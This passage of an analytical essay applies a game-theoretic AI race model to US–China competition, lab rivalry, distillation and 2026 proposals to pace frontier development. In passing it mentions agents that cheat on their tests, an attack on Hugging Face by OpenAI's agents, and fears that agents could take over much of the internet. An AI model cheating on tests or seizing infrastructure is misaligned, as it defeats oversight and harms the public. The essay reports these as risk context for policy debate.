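Undercutting is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, at which waiting and undercutting are each worth 0.3 to the follower. If the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the leader stays at 0.6, waiting is still worth 0.3 to the follower, but undercutting is worth 0.55. To remove the temptation, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 90%. The follower would then have to lower its own safety to 0.05 to draw level, compared with 0.3 before. Under these assumptions,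 a smaller gap makes both sides take more risk.

More competitors also make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five. But if two teams knew no one's capability, not even their own, both would choose complete safety. By this logic, benchmarks that show how close a race is could add to the danger.

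The formulas don't include political systems. Two American companies would cut safety for the same reason as an American and a Chinese one, so we don't need a political explanation if labs in both countries cut corners. But leaving political systems out doesn't show that they make no difference, and they could affect several parts of the calculation. Anyone who thinks a Chinese win would be very bad has a high e, for example, and Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead in AI. A government could also force all its labs to keep the same precautions, which would stop them from undercutting one another.

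### How well do the assumptions hold?

The paper measures a lead by how much safety work the leader could do and still stay ahead. For real labs, a rough equivalent is the lead in months divided by the number of months that full precautions would take. scaling01 guesses that American labs' more thorough testing could add about a month. With a lead of six and a half months, they could spend that month on testing and still be well ahead.

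The size of the gap matters much more for a long slowdown than for ordinary testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If full safety took two years, a lead of six and a half months would give a Δ of 0.27. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would then be 0.54. With the 1.5-month lead from the Artificial Analysis index, the leader's safety would be about 0.13.

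Some precautions may not slow a company down. An agent that cheats on its tests, for example, is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how safety can also help a company hire. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

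The race may not have a single winner either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot all have paying customers, and a lab that can accept second place has less reason to undercut. This could change if AI does more of the work of building AI, since the first lab to automate its research might then get far ahead of the rest. Amodei says AI's contribution to this work has already made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The paper also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a careful leader offers less protection when anyone can download the third-place model.

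The largest problem with applying the theory to the United States and China is that labs also compete at home. How safely the leader acts depends on its nearest rival, which for an American lab is usually another American lab. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152, while leading models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored about 145. With these gaps, Google would have felt more pressure from China than from OpenAI only if it minded a Chinese win more than four times as much as an OpenAI win. The difference between the two American scores is within the margin of error, so Google may have had no lead.

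Chinese labs face even more competition at home. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. The Business Times describes a brutal price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some labs distilled Claude "just to be fast", partly because of this competition.

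### When officials and labs point to the other country

The US order on frontier models is the clearest case of race pressure. Trump declined to sign it in May, citing America's lead, and signed a weaker version in June.

In September, American officials made similar arguments against a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China (Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Trump said that staying ahead was important and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). His former AI adviser David Sacks had estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

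Labs use the argument too. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic's revised safety framework makes a pause depend on what competitors do, but those competitors include OpenAI and Google as well as Chinese labs.

Chinese officials have made the race argument far less openly than American politicians, though they may use it in private. When the state security minister mentioned American models in September, he was asking for stronger safeguards.

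These statements don't prove that the race caused the decisions. Johnson also said that AI companies can regulate themselves, so he might have opposed a moratorium anyway. The timing also doesn't fit a simple link between a smaller gap and more risk-taking. Trump weakened his order when the best Chinese models were, by CAISI's measure, about eight months behind, and he backed the stricter September accord after K3 had narrowed the gap. Chinese labs also began to publish more safety tests as they caught up. However, models became more dangerous in the same months and caused several incidents, which may have hidden the effect of a smaller gap.

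Perceptions of the gap may matter more than its measured size. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a visit to Washington where several people said the United States needed a larger lead before it could slow down, but none could say how large. Many also worry about Chinese advantages that have little effect on the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful computation.

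If Qian is right, a larger lead won't make the leader much safer, because the leader will never feel far enough ahead. This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader becomes completely safe once Δ is at least as large as e.

### Would a slower leader slow the follower?

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs would continue at full speed if American labs slowed down. The usual objection to an American slowdown assumes they would. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they save effort by distilling American models, using methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buying similar training environments more cheaply. They would lose some of that help if American labs slowed down.

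Suppose American labs halved their speed for a year, making only as much progress as they used to make in six months. If Chinese labs started six and a half months behind and didn't slow down, the gap would shrink to half a month. If they slowed by half as much as the Americans, it would shrink to three and a half months. If they slowed by as much as the Americans, it wouldn't change.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before release would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese labs would have to wait for new models to learn from. But ChinaTalk concedes that release delays don't slow the growth of capabilities. American labs would still have the stronger models internally, where an accident can also happen, so delaying release, which protects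 the lead best, would do the least to reduce the danger that worries Amodei.

Chinese innovation is the main evidence against the follower argument. DeepSeek and Moonshot worked out how to train reasoning models without a description of OpenAI's method. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) also cites Moonshot's agent swarms as a Chinese advance and concludes that ending unauthorised distillation would "slow, not stop" China's progress. Chinese labs could also keep improving methods such as sparse attention without any new American model to study.

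But most of these advances helped Chinese labs reach goals that American products had already shown to be possible. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. AI Under Heaven therefore argues that an American slowdown "may be no bad thing". Chinese labs would probably slow down somewhat with nobody to follow, but no one has measured by how much. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 or 14 months is only an estimate of how far behind they would be.

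If export controls and measures against distillation work, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but their progress will also depend less on American releases. A later American slowdown would then slow them less.

### The 2026 calls to pace development

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. Amodei took up the idea in September. He was worried about AI's growing role in building its successors and about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

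His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then try to coordinate with China. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also supported the call, but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research.

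Amodei wrote that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China, and he wants to protect that lead with chip controls and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. One wait would fit within a lead of six or seven months even if Chinese labs didn't slow down. Three waits would take six to nine months and could use up the whole lead.

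Critics distrust the people making the proposal. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted by Global Times, expects no company to slow down and thinks each wants only its rivals to. Other Chinese experts in the same article call the plan an attempt to contain China.

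That reaction matters even if the experts are wrong about Amodei's motives. In the race model, safety depends on Δ/e, so controls that doubled the American lead would not improve safety if they also doubled enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity directly, through trust, shared discoveries or joint projects. The Center for American Progress urged the two governments to start small by using their September talks to share concerns about loss of control and discuss how both could moderate the pace of development.
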